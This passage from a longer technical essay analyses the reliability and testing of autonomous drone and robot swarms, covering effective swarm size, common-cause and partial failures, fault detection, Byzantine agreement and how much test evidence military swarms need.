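| Term | Meaning | If it doubles, the effective swarm size |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of vehicles at the start | doubles, or slightly more than doubles with communication |
| V | Speed of each vehicle | doubles |
| R_s | Distance the sonar covers on each side of the vehicle | doubles |
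| λ | Average rate at which each vehicle drops out | halves |
| A | Total area to search | halves |

Dividing V by λ gives the average distance a vehicle travels before it drops out. Multiplying that distance by R_s gives half the area the vehicle would sweep over that distance, since the sonar covers both sides. The formula compares this half-area with the area to be searched, then scales the result by the size of the group.

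Suppose vehicles travel 10 km on average before dropping out, have a sonar range of 10 metres and must search one square kilometre. The fraction in the formula is then 10,000 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.1, and eleven communicating vehicles have an effective swarm size of 0.1 × (11 − 1) = 1. The curve for communicating groups levels off at about this size, with nearly the whole area searched. If the sonar range were 20 metres, six vehicles would have the same effective size, 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1, so the formula predicts that they would do about as well as the eleven. A planner can do this calculation in seconds once someone has done the millions of runs.

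Groups without communication needed about three times the effective swarm size of a communicating group to search 20 per cent of the area, and about ten times to search 80 per cent. Clark and colleagues estimated that these groups would need an effective size of more than 10 for full coverage. This looks like an extrapolation, because the curve was still rising at the end of the range they simulated.

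These results are a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can predict emergent behaviour. A short formula summarises the average result, although Clark and colleagues say that the form of such curves is hard or impossible to guess from the rules. The search is a fairly easy test, though, because the vehicles follow planned lanes and each one's behaviour depends on the others only when they share data or when one drops out.

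A simulation of two opposing swarms was less orderly. Both sides had the same number of machines, the same equipment and the same way of keeping together, but only one side had a rule for avoiding the other. That side won in the example Clark and colleagues describe, and they say its advantage would have been hard to predict without running the simulation. They also found that success could end abruptly when one setting fell below a critical value, although the relevant equations were all smooth.

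Such a threshold can mislead anyone who forecasts from a few tests. Suppose an engineer tests a swarm with a setting at 10, 8 and 6 and sees performance decline gently. She might expect slightly worse performance at 4, but if there is a threshold at 5, the swarm will fail almost completely. Simulations can reveal the threshold only if they include settings on both sides of it.

The formula is also reliable only for groups like those that Clark and colleagues simulated. For a single vehicle with communication, it gives an effective size of zero and so predicts that the vehicle will search nothing, although a lone vehicle could search part of the area and return. This doesn't contradict the data, because the smallest simulated group had four vehicles, but it shows that a formula can fit millions of runs and still fail just outside their range.

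Clark and colleagues forecast only averages and leave the spread around them to future work. An average coverage of 80 per cent could mean that the group covers about 80 per cent every time, or that it covers everything on four missions out of five and nothing on the fifth. They also leave lost and delayed messages to future work, and in their search the whole group learns of a loss immediately. Lost messages severely disrupted the bundle auction in Lott and Honary's experiment, so real radio links could change the curve considerably.

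Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found universal laws, and they leave the comparison with physical machines to separate research. Their results show that, after extensive simulation, developers can forecast a group's average performance within the model and range of conditions they have studied. An enemy who jams the radios or sets out decoys may push a real swarm beyond that range, where Klare's worry about unforeseen tactics is most reasonable.

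## How failures combine across a swarm

In the seabed searches that Clark and colleagues simulated, vehicles dropped out at random, and a lost vehicle did nothing further to hinder the others. Real machines can also fail together from a shared cause, or keep running while malfunctioning. Both possibilities weaken a popular argument that swarms are robust because losing any one machine would not stop the group.

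Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in numbers*, complain that writers on swarm intelligence often assert that swarms are robust but less often support this with theory or experiments. They do agree that a swarm without a command hierarchy has "no common mode failure point". But they analyse only random faults in individual robots, which they distinguish from design errors. If every robot runs the same program, an error in that program is a single point of failure even though no robot is in charge.

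### When a group needs only some of its machines

The argument is strongest when machines fail independently. If a group needs at least k of its n machines, the chance that it works is:

R = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Here p is each machine's chance of working, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i machines out of n. The formula adds the chance that exactly k machines work to the chance that exactly k + 1 work, and so on up to n.

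Suppose a swarm of 16 machines needs at least eight to work, and each works with probability 0.9. The swarm then fails only if nine or more machines fail. There are 11,440 ways to pick nine machines out of 16, and each has a probability of 0.1^9 × 0.9^7, so exactly nine machines fail in about 5.5 of every million missions. Losing ten or more adds about 0.5, for a total of about 6 swarm failures per million missions, compared with 100,000 for a single machine.

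### One fault that stops every machine

If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, in this case one fault that stops all 16 machines, the swarm fails at least 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the swarm to 32 machines makes independent failures even less important but leaves that 5 per cent unchanged. Even a shared fault that struck once in 100,000 missions would defeat the 16-machine swarm more often than all the independent failures combined.

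Flying one machine at a time doesn't reveal this problem. If a machine fails on 10 per cent of missions, all of those failures may have causes that affect only that machine, or half may have causes that would have stopped every other machine too. Its record would look the same either way, but a swarm of 16 would fail on about 6 missions in a million in the first case and about 50,000 in a million in the second.

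A shared fault also makes the group's results harder to predict. When the 100 search drones, each with its own sector, failed independently, they covered between 84 and 96 sectors on about 97 missions in 100. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one fault grounds them all, that drops to about 92 missions in 100. The average falls from 90 to 85.5 sectors, and the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 20, because the total is usually near 90 and occasionally zero. Adding drones no longer helps much. With independent failures, going from 100 drones to 400 cut the standard deviation from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent of the average. With the shared fault, it stays at about 23 per cent.

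Real swarms share several things that could cause such a failure:

- The drones may run identical software. If the program crashes whenever the measured wind speed is exactly zero, a calm evening could bring down all of them. Copies of one learned network also tend to make the same mistakes.
- They may all get their positions from the same satellite signals, so the whole group can lose its way at the same moment.
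- They fly in the same weather. Ice that forms on one drone's propellers will probably form on the others.
- They may carry the same wrong map, so a power line missing from it endangers every drone that flies that way.

A shared cause can also act slowly. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, notes that dust and debris on motors and sensors are among the most common causes of failure in the field. Robots working in the same dusty place all wear out, though at different rates.

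A navigation fault can be more dangerous in a large swarm than in a small one. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) examined how false position data affected swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones. It found more weaknesses in the larger swarms because they were denser, which made it harder for the drones to avoid one another.

Adding more drones of the same type does little to address any of these causes. A second means of navigation or a second supplier's software can help, but drones with different software may also misinterpret one another's actions, as separately trained programs did in the card game Hanabi.

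### Why a half-working machine can be worse than a dead one

A partial failure is usually less serious than a complete one for the machine itself, but it may be worse for the group, because the faulty machine stays active and keeps influencing the others.

Winfield and Nembrini studied wheeled robots that find a beacon and surround it, much as marine robots might contain an oil spill. Each robot repeatedly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. To keep the group together, a robot turns back if it loses contact with a neighbour and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with that one. Robots that sense the beacon turn back whenever they lose contact with any neighbour, and this difference in behaviour draws the whole group towards the beacon.

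Winfield and Nembrini went through six faults and judged how each would affect the group if it occurred in one or a few robots:

| Fault | Staying together and in radio contact | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | No effect | Serious | Serious |
| Radio | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Sensors for avoiding collisions | No effect | No effect | Minor |
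| Beacon sensor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Control system | Minor | Serious (worst case) | Serious (worst case) |
| Everything | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The serious effects all come from a robot that can't travel but still communicates. Its neighbours treat it as a member of the group and try to stay with it, which anchors the group. A robot that has lost all power sends no messages, and the others drive round it. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. They apply to faults in under 5 per cent of the robots, a limit that Winfield and Nembrini considered very conservative based on their simulations.

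They also tried a simple formula for the group's reliability:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

If each robot has a 0.001 chance that only its motors fail and a 0.1 chance that it fails completely, the group works as long as no robot has lost only its motors and at least one hasn't failed completely. Reliability peaks at between three and four robots. By 100 robots it has fallen to about 90 per cent, because each added robot brings another chance of a motor failure. A large group is likewise more likely to make at least one wrongful strike. Winfield and Nembrini attach a "clear health warning" to this result. The formula assumes that a single motor failure always defeats the group, but in some of their simulations the group pulled free. They still judged the swarm robust overall, but urged designers to find ways to isolate partly working robots.

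### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect on ten small physical robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot steers away from any other that comes too close. If it hasn't had to do this for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the robots around it, which it recognises by their flashing infrared lights. It can sense whether the beacon is in view but not its direction. Robots that see the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view of it is blocked by others, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. This emergent movement requires at least five robots.

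When a robot's infrared sensors failed, the group slowed down but all of it reached the beacon. For motor failures and complete failures, Bjerknes and Winfield timed how long the rest of the group took to get clear of the failed robots, with ten runs for each condition:

| Failure | Average time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (estimated time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 | 174 |
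| One robot fails completely | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 | 172 |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 | Not given |

A dead robot delayed the others by about one minute, while a robot that had lost only its motors delayed them by about nine. The robot without motors kept flashing its lights, so the others kept turning towards it, and sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind with it. When two robots lost their motors, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and even in those runs it left up to three healthy robots behind. Ten runs is a small sample and the times varied widely, but the difference between the delays from one dead robot and one without motors is over three times its standard error.

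To estimate reliability, Bjerknes and Winfield started with the k-of-n formula. They set each robot's chance of still working after time t at e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. They took M to be eight hours, based on a two-year record of 13 other robots. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5 per cent after 100 minutes and about 92 per cent after 200.

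This version treats a failed robot as simply absent. To include anchoring, they changed two inputs. They raised k to 90 per cent of the group, because ten robots always got clear of one robot without motors but often failed to get clear of two. They also set t to the time the group needs to get clear, so the group fails if more than a tenth of its robots break down in that time. In earlier work on the same swarm, the group's speed was inversely proportional to the square root of N, and its diameter was proportional to the square root of N. The group has to travel half its diameter on average to leave a failed robot behind, so the time needed is proportional to N. The experiment with one failed robot gives t = 87.9 × N seconds.

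With these inputs, reliability is about 0.97 for 10 robots, 0.89 for 20 and 0.51 for 40. In this model, adding robots has already stopped helping by ten, the smallest group Bjerknes and Winfield plot, though they don't name a size at which it stops. The decline comes entirely from the extra time larger groups need to get clear. If 40 robots could get clear as quickly as ten, in just under 15 minutes, the same formula would give a reliability of 0.99.

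Better robots would help considerably. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that raising the average time before failure from 8 to 24 hours would let the group grow from 20 to 70 robots at a reliability of about 0.9. (They call this a fourfold improvement in the robots, but it is threefold.)

The exact figures deserve little weight because they are based on extending a rule about ten robots to groups of up to 100 and on assuming that every breakdown is the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge the problem with extending the rule, but argue that the general pattern should hold wherever failures can accumulate faster than a group recovers from them. They also distinguish teamwork, which needs several robots to interact, from parallel work, which any robot could do alone. Search drones with fixed sectors do parallel work, so a stuck drone needn't hold back the rest.

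*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) supports this distinction. In simulations, groups of 5, 10 or 20 robots collected resources while 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the robots had faults. In open space, a motor failure could severely hamper the affected robot but made little or no difference to the others. In corridors, a stuck robot could block the way. Failures also mattered more when the robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. Whether a swarm tolerates a broken machine therefore depends on the task and the place as well as the number of machines.

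### How one wrong report spreads

A machine can also cause errors in others by reporting false information. In the auction that Choi and colleagues describe, every machine accepts the highest bid it has received. If a faulty drone sends absurdly high bids for several fields, all the others will record it as the winner. The allocation has no conflicts, since each of those fields has exactly one owner, but the fields may never be searched.

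A single faulty robot can also distort a swarm that works by averaging. Suppose ten robots estimate how much of a floor is white, and nine of them correctly start at 25 per cent. The tenth is stuck at zero. In each round, the nine replace their estimates with the average of all ten. They move to 22.5 per cent, then 20.25, and after 20 rounds they are at about 3 per cent. The nine follow their rule correctly and agree with one another throughout, so their agreement does not show that the estimate is right.

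*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) simulated a similar task, in which robots estimated the share of white tiles on a floor where the true figure was also 25 per cent. Once robots sending false readings had driven the shared estimate towards zero, adding honest robots couldn't restore it. The remedy was to let the swarm remove members by a shared procedure, but the faulty robots then tried to remove honest ones.

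Faults that come and go are harder to trace than lasting ones, because the robot that caused the problem may be working normally by the time anyone checks it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of satellite navigation that briefly degrades among obstacles. The resulting position errors spread from robot to robot and gradually undermine coordination, although no robot appears to have failed.

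### What voting and cross-checking cost

A swarm can reduce errors by requiring several drones to confirm a report. Suppose a drone wrongly reports a field as clear one time in ten. If three drones check each field and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent, provided that the drones err independently. But each field then takes three times as much searching. If all three drones run the same neural network and get nearly the same view, the majority may still be wrong almost 10 per cent of the time.

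Oğuz and colleagues use cross-checking without a vote. Each robot in their 20-robot formations receives position information from the leader along a main path and sets up a backup path through other robots in advance. It compares the two versions, and if they differ too much, it uses the backup until the fault clears. The robots have to maintain the extra links even when nothing is wrong, and the method assumes that the leader has no faults.

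Filtering out bad values in a larger network takes many messages. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, notes that the traffic per round grows with the number of links, which in a dense network means it grows with the square of the number of machines. If every machine sends a message to every other, ten machines send 90 messages a round and 100 machines send 9,900.

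A classical result in computer science is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 machines to guarantee agreement when up to f of them are faulty and may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines.

Three machines are too few to tolerate one that sends false or conflicting messages. Suppose A sends B and C an order to turn back, but C reports to B that A's order was to continue. B can't determine whether C misreported the order or A sent two different orders. Adding a fourth machine, D, gives B three accounts of A's order, one from A and one each from C and D, so B can follow the majority. If A is faulty and sends different orders, the other three can still reach the same decision by exchanging the orders they received.

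The result assumes that messages between working machines arrive intact and within a known time, and that a receiver always knows who sent a message. It also assumes enough separate routes between machines, because a faulty machine in the middle could alter everything that passes through it. If machines can sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, a faulty machine can't invent an order from another, and smaller groups can agree. Fischer and colleagues proved that if message delays have no limit, agreement can't be guaranteed when even one machine may stop.

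The swarm of 16 needs eight working machines, so it can lose eight that simply stop. But it can guarantee agreement with only five that are arbitrarily faulty, since 16 = 3 × 5 + 1. If each machine independently has a 0.1 chance of an arbitrary fault, more than five will have one on about 3.3 missions in 1,000. If each instead has the same chance of stopping, more than eight will stop on about 6 missions in a million. The guarantee covers only agreement, so the swarm can still agree on the wrong target if a decoy deceives every machine's sensor.

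### Finding the faulty machine

A swarm has to recognise a faulty machine before it can isolate it. Silence is the easiest sign. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a design in which drones send regular "heartbeat" signals and the swarm removes any drone whose signal stops. A drone that detects a fault in itself tells the others. But Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka point out in *Bugs with Features* (2025) that a heartbeat check may miss a robot that can't move but keeps broadcasting. Such a robot can anchor the swarm, so it does more harm than the dead robots the check catches.

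Even a complete breakdown can be hard to detect. Clemente and Feletti (2025), in *Fault Detection and Identification by Autonomous Mobile Robots*, studied twelve combinations of what robots can remember or signal and how their actions are timed. They give methods for detecting that a robot has crashed for three of these combinations. In all three, the robots can signal to one another and either act in step or take turns. Identifying which robot has crashed is a further problem.

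In simulations by Shefi and colleagues, robots modelled on young locusts judge each neighbour by how it moves. A moving robot can't easily separate its own motion from a neighbour's, so each robot pauses now and then to look. But a paused robot looks just like a broken one, and others may avoid it by mistake, though short pauses reduce this risk.

A healthy robot may also perform badly because a faulty one is interfering with it. Cui notes that neighbours that vote on which robots are faulty tend to flag these victims too, while a robot that checks only itself will miss harm from outside. If the swarm removed every robot that performs badly, it could lose more members than it would to the original fault. Cui's simulated robots instead exchange signals of "stress". A robot is probably the source if its stress comes mainly from inside, and probably a victim if it comes mainly from other robots.

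Most measured detection rates come from simulation, as *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019) also observed. It tested a method on seven real robots, which learned to tell normal from faulty behaviour as they worked. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary of an earlier EU project, reports that a large swarm detected faults within three minutes in over 90 per cent of the conditions tested, with false alarms under 2 per cent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 real robots that collected data for shared training. One lost contact with a motion sensor and was back at work 13 minutes later while the others carried on, but a single recovery can't establish a detection rate.

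*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) gives more exact figures, though for drones in simulation and not for a swarm. Its method detected 93.84 per cent of anomalies and had a false-positive rate of 2.33 per cent. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones has one faulty member and checks each drone once at those rates. It will probably catch the faulty drone, but on average it will also flag 2.3 healthy ones, so about seven in ten flagged drones will be healthy. If it checks every minute for half an hour, and false alarms are independent, about half of the healthy drones will be flagged at least once.

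Requiring several warnings in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) takes this approach. In two experiments with four robots, its method took 11 time steps to detect a noisy sensor and 8 to detect a robot that misjudged its own progress. Small errors were harder to detect than large ones. Cui cites an average delay of about 51 seconds for an established method in which robots compare their neighbours' behaviour, which is long enough for a faulty drone to send many wrong reports.

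O'Keeffe points out that methods which learn what is normal from the group itself can't easily detect a common-cause failure that affects most of the robots. If dust has slowed 15 robots out of 20, slow movement looks normal, and the five that still work properly stand out. He therefore sees a continuing need for a model of correct behaviour that doesn't depend on what the majority is doing.

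## How much testing a swarm needs

A swarm often can't detect its own faults in flight, so testers have to find as many as they can beforehand. Testing each machine alone isn't enough, because a group can fail even if every machine in it has passed. The racing drones trained to fly alone, for example, were fast by themselves but usually collided at the first gate when four flew together.

In a solo test, the tester has to supply the messages other machines would have sent, and will usually supply accurate ones that arrive on time. Drones A and B would have passed such a test, although both flew south when a real message went missing.

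Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, found a similar problem when they reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They studied AI command software that pursues goals, chooses its own tools and delegates work to other software. Two components can each produce a valid output and still conflict when combined, and it can be hard to trace the resulting behaviour to either one. This description also fits the two drones, since flying south was a valid choice for each.

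### From software to the full group

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to start small, because a complete autonomous system can meet too many situations for anyone to test them all. They should begin with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, then test larger assemblies, whole vehicles and finally teams. For a swarm, this suggests five stages:

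| Stage | What it can reveal that the stage before can't |
|---|---|
| Software alone | Crashes, wrong calculations, rules that give no answer when two bids are equal |
| One vehicle | Braking distance, battery life, sensor errors caused by vibration |
| A pair | Effects of lost or late messages, two machines choosing the same task |
| A small group | Failed relays, a group that splits in two, one false report spreading |
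| Full size | Overloaded radio channels, crowded airspace, slow spread of information |

The coastal simulation by Borghoff and colleagues shows why a vehicle has to move during a test. By default, each vehicle's safety monitor blocked commands when an obstacle came within 1.5 metres. A software test could confirm this, but an aircraft approaching at 5 metres a second needed about 4 metres to stop, so blocking commands at 1.5 metres would have been too late.

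A test with two machines can't show what happens when a message has to pass through a third. Some group behaviour also needs a minimum number of machines. In one case, small robots moved together towards a beacon only in groups of at least five. A full-size swarm may also send so many messages that they overload the radio channel.

Testers still need the early stages, because it is much easier to trace a fault in two machines than in a hundred. The Department of Defense also recommends alternating between cheap simulations and expensive but more realistic flight tests. Testers first run large batches of simulations to find the conditions in which the system starts to fail, then run flight tests in those conditions, because they learn little where the system is certain to fail or succeed. If the flight results don't match the simulations, the simulation model is usually wrong, so the testers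 correct it and run the batches again.

The Department calls integration testing, the last stage, "necessary but not sufficient" for finding out how systems will work together in operation or for detecting all their emergent behaviour.

### What a swarm adds to the test conditions

Any autonomous machine may meet different weather, ground, light, bystanders and enemies. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations could easily run into billions or trillions. A swarm adds at least six more variables:

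- The number of machines can change from mission to mission.
- Machines can drop out at different moments, and one that has lost its motors may go on sending messages.
- Radio links can lose or delay messages, either at random or all at once behind a hill.
- The machines can start close together or far apart, and take off in a different order.
- Some machines may run older software than others. In a group of eight with two versions, there are 254 ways to mix them.
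- An opposing side can jam the radios, set out decoys or shoot down particular machines.

Suppose a tester chooses four group sizes, four patterns of loss, four levels of link quality, five starting layouts, three mixes of software and five kinds of enemy behaviour. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 4,800 combinations. Flying each one once, in one kind of weather and over one piece of ground, would take 1,200 days at four flights a day.

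With these numbers, 25 carefully chosen flights are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, so every starting layout meets every kind of enemy. US defence regulations require statistical planning of this general kind. But 25 flights could easily miss a fault that needs three particular settings together, or one that appears only occasionally.

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that such planning can guarantee adequate coverage. They argue that the range of possible situations is too complex and that the system's responses to small changes in input are too irregular. It is also hard to draw a representative sample of situations, because no one knows how often each will occur. Careful planning is still the best use of 25 flights, but it can't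 guarantee how the swarm will behave in the other 4,775 combinations.

The enemy's behaviour is the hardest variable to sample because the enemy chooses it. Suppose a swarm always fails under an unusual pattern of jamming that comes up in one random test in a thousand. An enemy who discovers the pattern will use it every time. The Department of Defense therefore recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and software search for weaknesses, and testers repeat the search as they learn more about the system.

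Borghoff and colleagues found a serious weakness in their own vehicles by simulating an attack. At first, each safety monitor relied on the vehicle's control software to carry out its veto. When the researchers simulated control software hijacked by an attacker, the software ignored the veto, and the monitor prevented none of the resulting collisions. They then put an independent gate between the control software and the autopilot, and the monitor prevented every collision caused by hijacked software or a forged mission. Ordinary test flights would not have revealed this weakness, because uncompromised software carries out the veto. However, testers can imitate only the attacks they think of, and the Department acknowledges that their assumptions about an enemy may be wrong.

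### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a swarm has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 test programmes of the same length would finish without a failure.

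| Runs without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% (15% by the 3/n rule) |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean runs are compatible with a swarm that never fails and with one that fails on one mission in eight. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean runs, which takes 750 days at four flights a day. If one of the runs fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740.

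Testers can learn a swarm's average performance much faster. If the 100 search drones fail independently, 20 flights would usually be enough to estimate their average coverage to within about 1.4 sectors. But if a shared fault also grounds the whole group on 5 per cent of missions, 36 per cent of 20-flight test programmes (0.95^20) would miss the fault and overestimate the average.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which test flights often aren't. Twenty flights on a breezy afternoon would not expose a bug that crashes the software when the measured wind speed is exactly zero. The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions that the testers flew. If they fly 25 different combinations once each without a failure, the bound on the average failure rate across those combinations is 11 per cent, but the bound for any single combination is still 95 per cent.

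### Why a hundred machines may count as one trial

Whether a swarm splits in two or leaves a field unsearched depends on the whole group, so one flight of 100 machines tests this once, not 100 times. After 20 flights without such a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the swarm's size.

For something like a motor failure, 20 flights of 100 machines can be counted as 2,000 trials, giving a bound of 0.15 per cent, if the motors fail independently and the question is about one motor. If the question is whether any motor in the group will fail, 0.15 per cent per machine works out at 14 per cent per flight of 100, the same as before.

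Trials are harder to count when the failure is a strike on the wrong target. Each strike comes from one machine, but the machines share software and act on one another's reports. Twenty flights of 100 machines amount to 20 trials if the machines always err together, and to 2,000 if they err independently. A test record with no wrong strikes can't show which number is closer, because it contains no errors to compare. Anyone who claims the larger number needs separate evidence that the machines err independently.

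### The size of published trials

Dstl says the British Army's experiments lasted eight weeks and used eight aircraft, but does not give the number of flights. If the whole group had flown once every weekday without a failure, that would be 40 trials and an upper bound of 7 per cent on the failure rate. Five flights a day without a failure would lower the bound to 1.5 per cent. Dstl also says the trials let the Army judge whether the two industry versions could complete representative battlefield tasks. A few dozen flights can be enough for that, but not for measuring errors that occur once in a thousand missions.

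The Ukrainian news site izvestia.kiev.ua, citing The Telegraph, reports that Applied Intuition, which led one of the two British teams, has made more than 200 test flights. The site also describes a trial in Wales in which two of eight quadcopters scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for a column of armoured vehicles. The group carried out a simulated bombing once an operator gave permission.

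Two hundred flights without a failure, all by the whole group with the same software, would give a bound of 1.5 per cent. But the report doesn't say how many of the flights used all eight drones or how many went wrong. It does say that developers built the swarm in four months, so the software probably changed many times. The true bound could be much higher. A rate of 1.5 per cent might be acceptable for failing to find a vehicle but not for bombing the wrong one.

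These trials also reveal little about larger groups, which may do much worse, as the simulated racing drones did when their number doubled.

Simulated tests can also have few runs. Borghoff and colleagues ran 60 simulations in which the evidence was conflicting, out of date or unauthorised, and the system correctly launched no mission in any of them. Those results alone put an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the rate of wrongful launches in such cases. But an engineer can also read the rules that block these missions, so she needn't rely only on the test results.

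### Evidence beyond the number of flights

Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces already accept some equipment without testing it thousands of times. For example, armed forces field explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million. Establishing that figure by testing alone would take about three million tests without such a failure. Sparrow and colleagues suggest combining all the available evidence on an autonomous system into a single written argument that it is dependable. The comparison with explosives is limited, because engineers understand what sets off an explosive far better than they understand a learned policy.

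Analysis can find faults that a test programme has missed. The Department of Defense describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. For each command, the team considered what would happen if it never came, came when unwanted, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or stopped too soon. The aircraft had already passed through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical problems and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures before take-off. The same questions would suit a swarm. In the collision in the coastal simulation, for example, the second order to intercept was an unwanted command.

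Testers can also combine real and simulated machines. If eight real drones fly while a computer simulates 92 others, the real ones can receive as many messages as they would in a group of 100. This costs far less than flying 100 drones, but the simulated drones take up no airspace and don't crowd the radio channel unless testers add that effect. The Department calls this approach live, virtual and constructive testing, and recommends starting mostly with simulation and adding real equipment as the system matures. Simulation also lets testers stage cases that are hard to arrange with live aircraft. Borghoff and colleagues give the examples of a supervisor who withholds permission after the system has confirmed a threat, and a sensor that fails during an interception.

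The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the rest of a system's software if a validated onboard safety monitor can block unacceptable decisions. This makes sense for a rule that each machine can check by itself, such as staying inside a boundary, but it is much less convincing for properties of the whole swarm. A drone cannot detect from its own sensors that the group has left a field unsearched, and the monitors in the coastal simulation were working when the two aircraft collided.

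The Department also wants testing to continue from early development until the system leaves service. It expects that testers often won't be able to finish before a system enters service, and that many of the most serious failures will be very rare. It recommends monitoring systems in service and having "red teams" try to make them fail. Every mission then adds to the record, but if a fault remains, people near the mission may be hurt before anyone discovers it. The early missions should therefore be ones in which a failure would do little harm.

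One way to do this is task-based certification, in which the Department would approve a system only for the tasks it has shown it can do, much as a trainee qualifies for one job at a time. A swarm's approval should state its operating envelope, meaning the conditions, area, duration and number of machines it covers. For example, an armed force might approve eight drones to search open sea for an hour. Sending sixteen, or flying eight over a town, would need a new approval with its own evidence. The Department plans to add a case study of swarm autonomy to a later version of the guidebook.

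### Checking how the machines decide

A machine can pass a test for the wrong reason. In an example from the Department of Defense, a self-driving vehicle stops at stop signs because it has learned to stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red. It would pass a test that used only ordinary stop signs, but it would also stop for a lorry of the same shade.

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers can't verify such a system from its results alone. They divide a decision into perceiving the surroundings, reasoning about them and selecting an action. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, its camera may have failed to detect her, its software may have misjudged where she was going, or the software may have predicted her path correctly and selected a bad response. Each fault needs a different repair, and a tester who sees only the collision can't tell them apart. Sparrow and colleagues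 therefore want instruments that record what happens inside the software, though they note that space, weight and power will sometimes limit what a machine can carry. This will be a particular problem for small drones.

A swarm's records also have to include the messages between drones. Drone A flew south without any fault in its own perception, reasoning or choice of action, so only a record of what B sent and what A received would show that a message was missing. The drones' clocks have to agree, or investigators may put the messages in the wrong order.

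### When the software changes

An update weakens the evidence from earlier tests because those tests examined different software. With the overnight updates that Shield AI expects, a group that made four clean flights a day would have an upper bound of 53 per cent on each version's failure rate. A year would produce 1,460 clean flights, but testers could pool them only after showing that the 365 versions behave alike.

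After a system changes, testers usually repeat earlier tests on the new version, which is called regression testing. This can show that the cases which used to pass still do and that old faults haven't returned, but it can't reveal a new fault in a situation the old tests never covered. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons therefore also requires testers to check that critical safety features still work and to look for new operating states, which then need their own tests. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require a new operational test of the whole system.

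Regression testing is harder for a swarm than for one machine. Testers can often check a single planner by replaying recorded sensor data and comparing its choices with the old version's. In a swarm, the recorded messages came from machines responding to the old software. If the new version sends drone A north where the old one sent it south, drone B would have replied differently, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. Testers have to run the whole group again, with every machine free to respond. They also have to test old and new versions together if some drones might miss an update.

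The Department of Defense suggests keeping critical code separate from the rest, so that a minor change needs only limited testing. This works only if the separation also covers shared resources. For example, a new video display that keeps a drone's processor slightly busier could change the route its planner finds in the time allowed, or delay a bid, even though nobody has changed the planning or bidding code.

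Developers can also be discouraged from fixing a fault because the repair would invalidate earlier test results. Borghoff and colleagues found that their system could treat a threat as newly confirmed when some of the evidence was about two seconds old. The correction was simple, but they postponed it because it would have changed every measurement in their paper. That decision was reasonable for a simulation, but in a weapons programme the same reasoning could leave a known fault in service.

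Test evidence can go out of date even if nobody updates the software. Richard and colleagues note that software that remembers earlier tasks changes from week to week. Where testing leaves uncertainty, they propose setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining risk. For a swarm, those conditions might include a new software version, a larger group, a different radio or a kind of jamming the testers never tried.

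## Simulation, formal proof and physical trials of swarms

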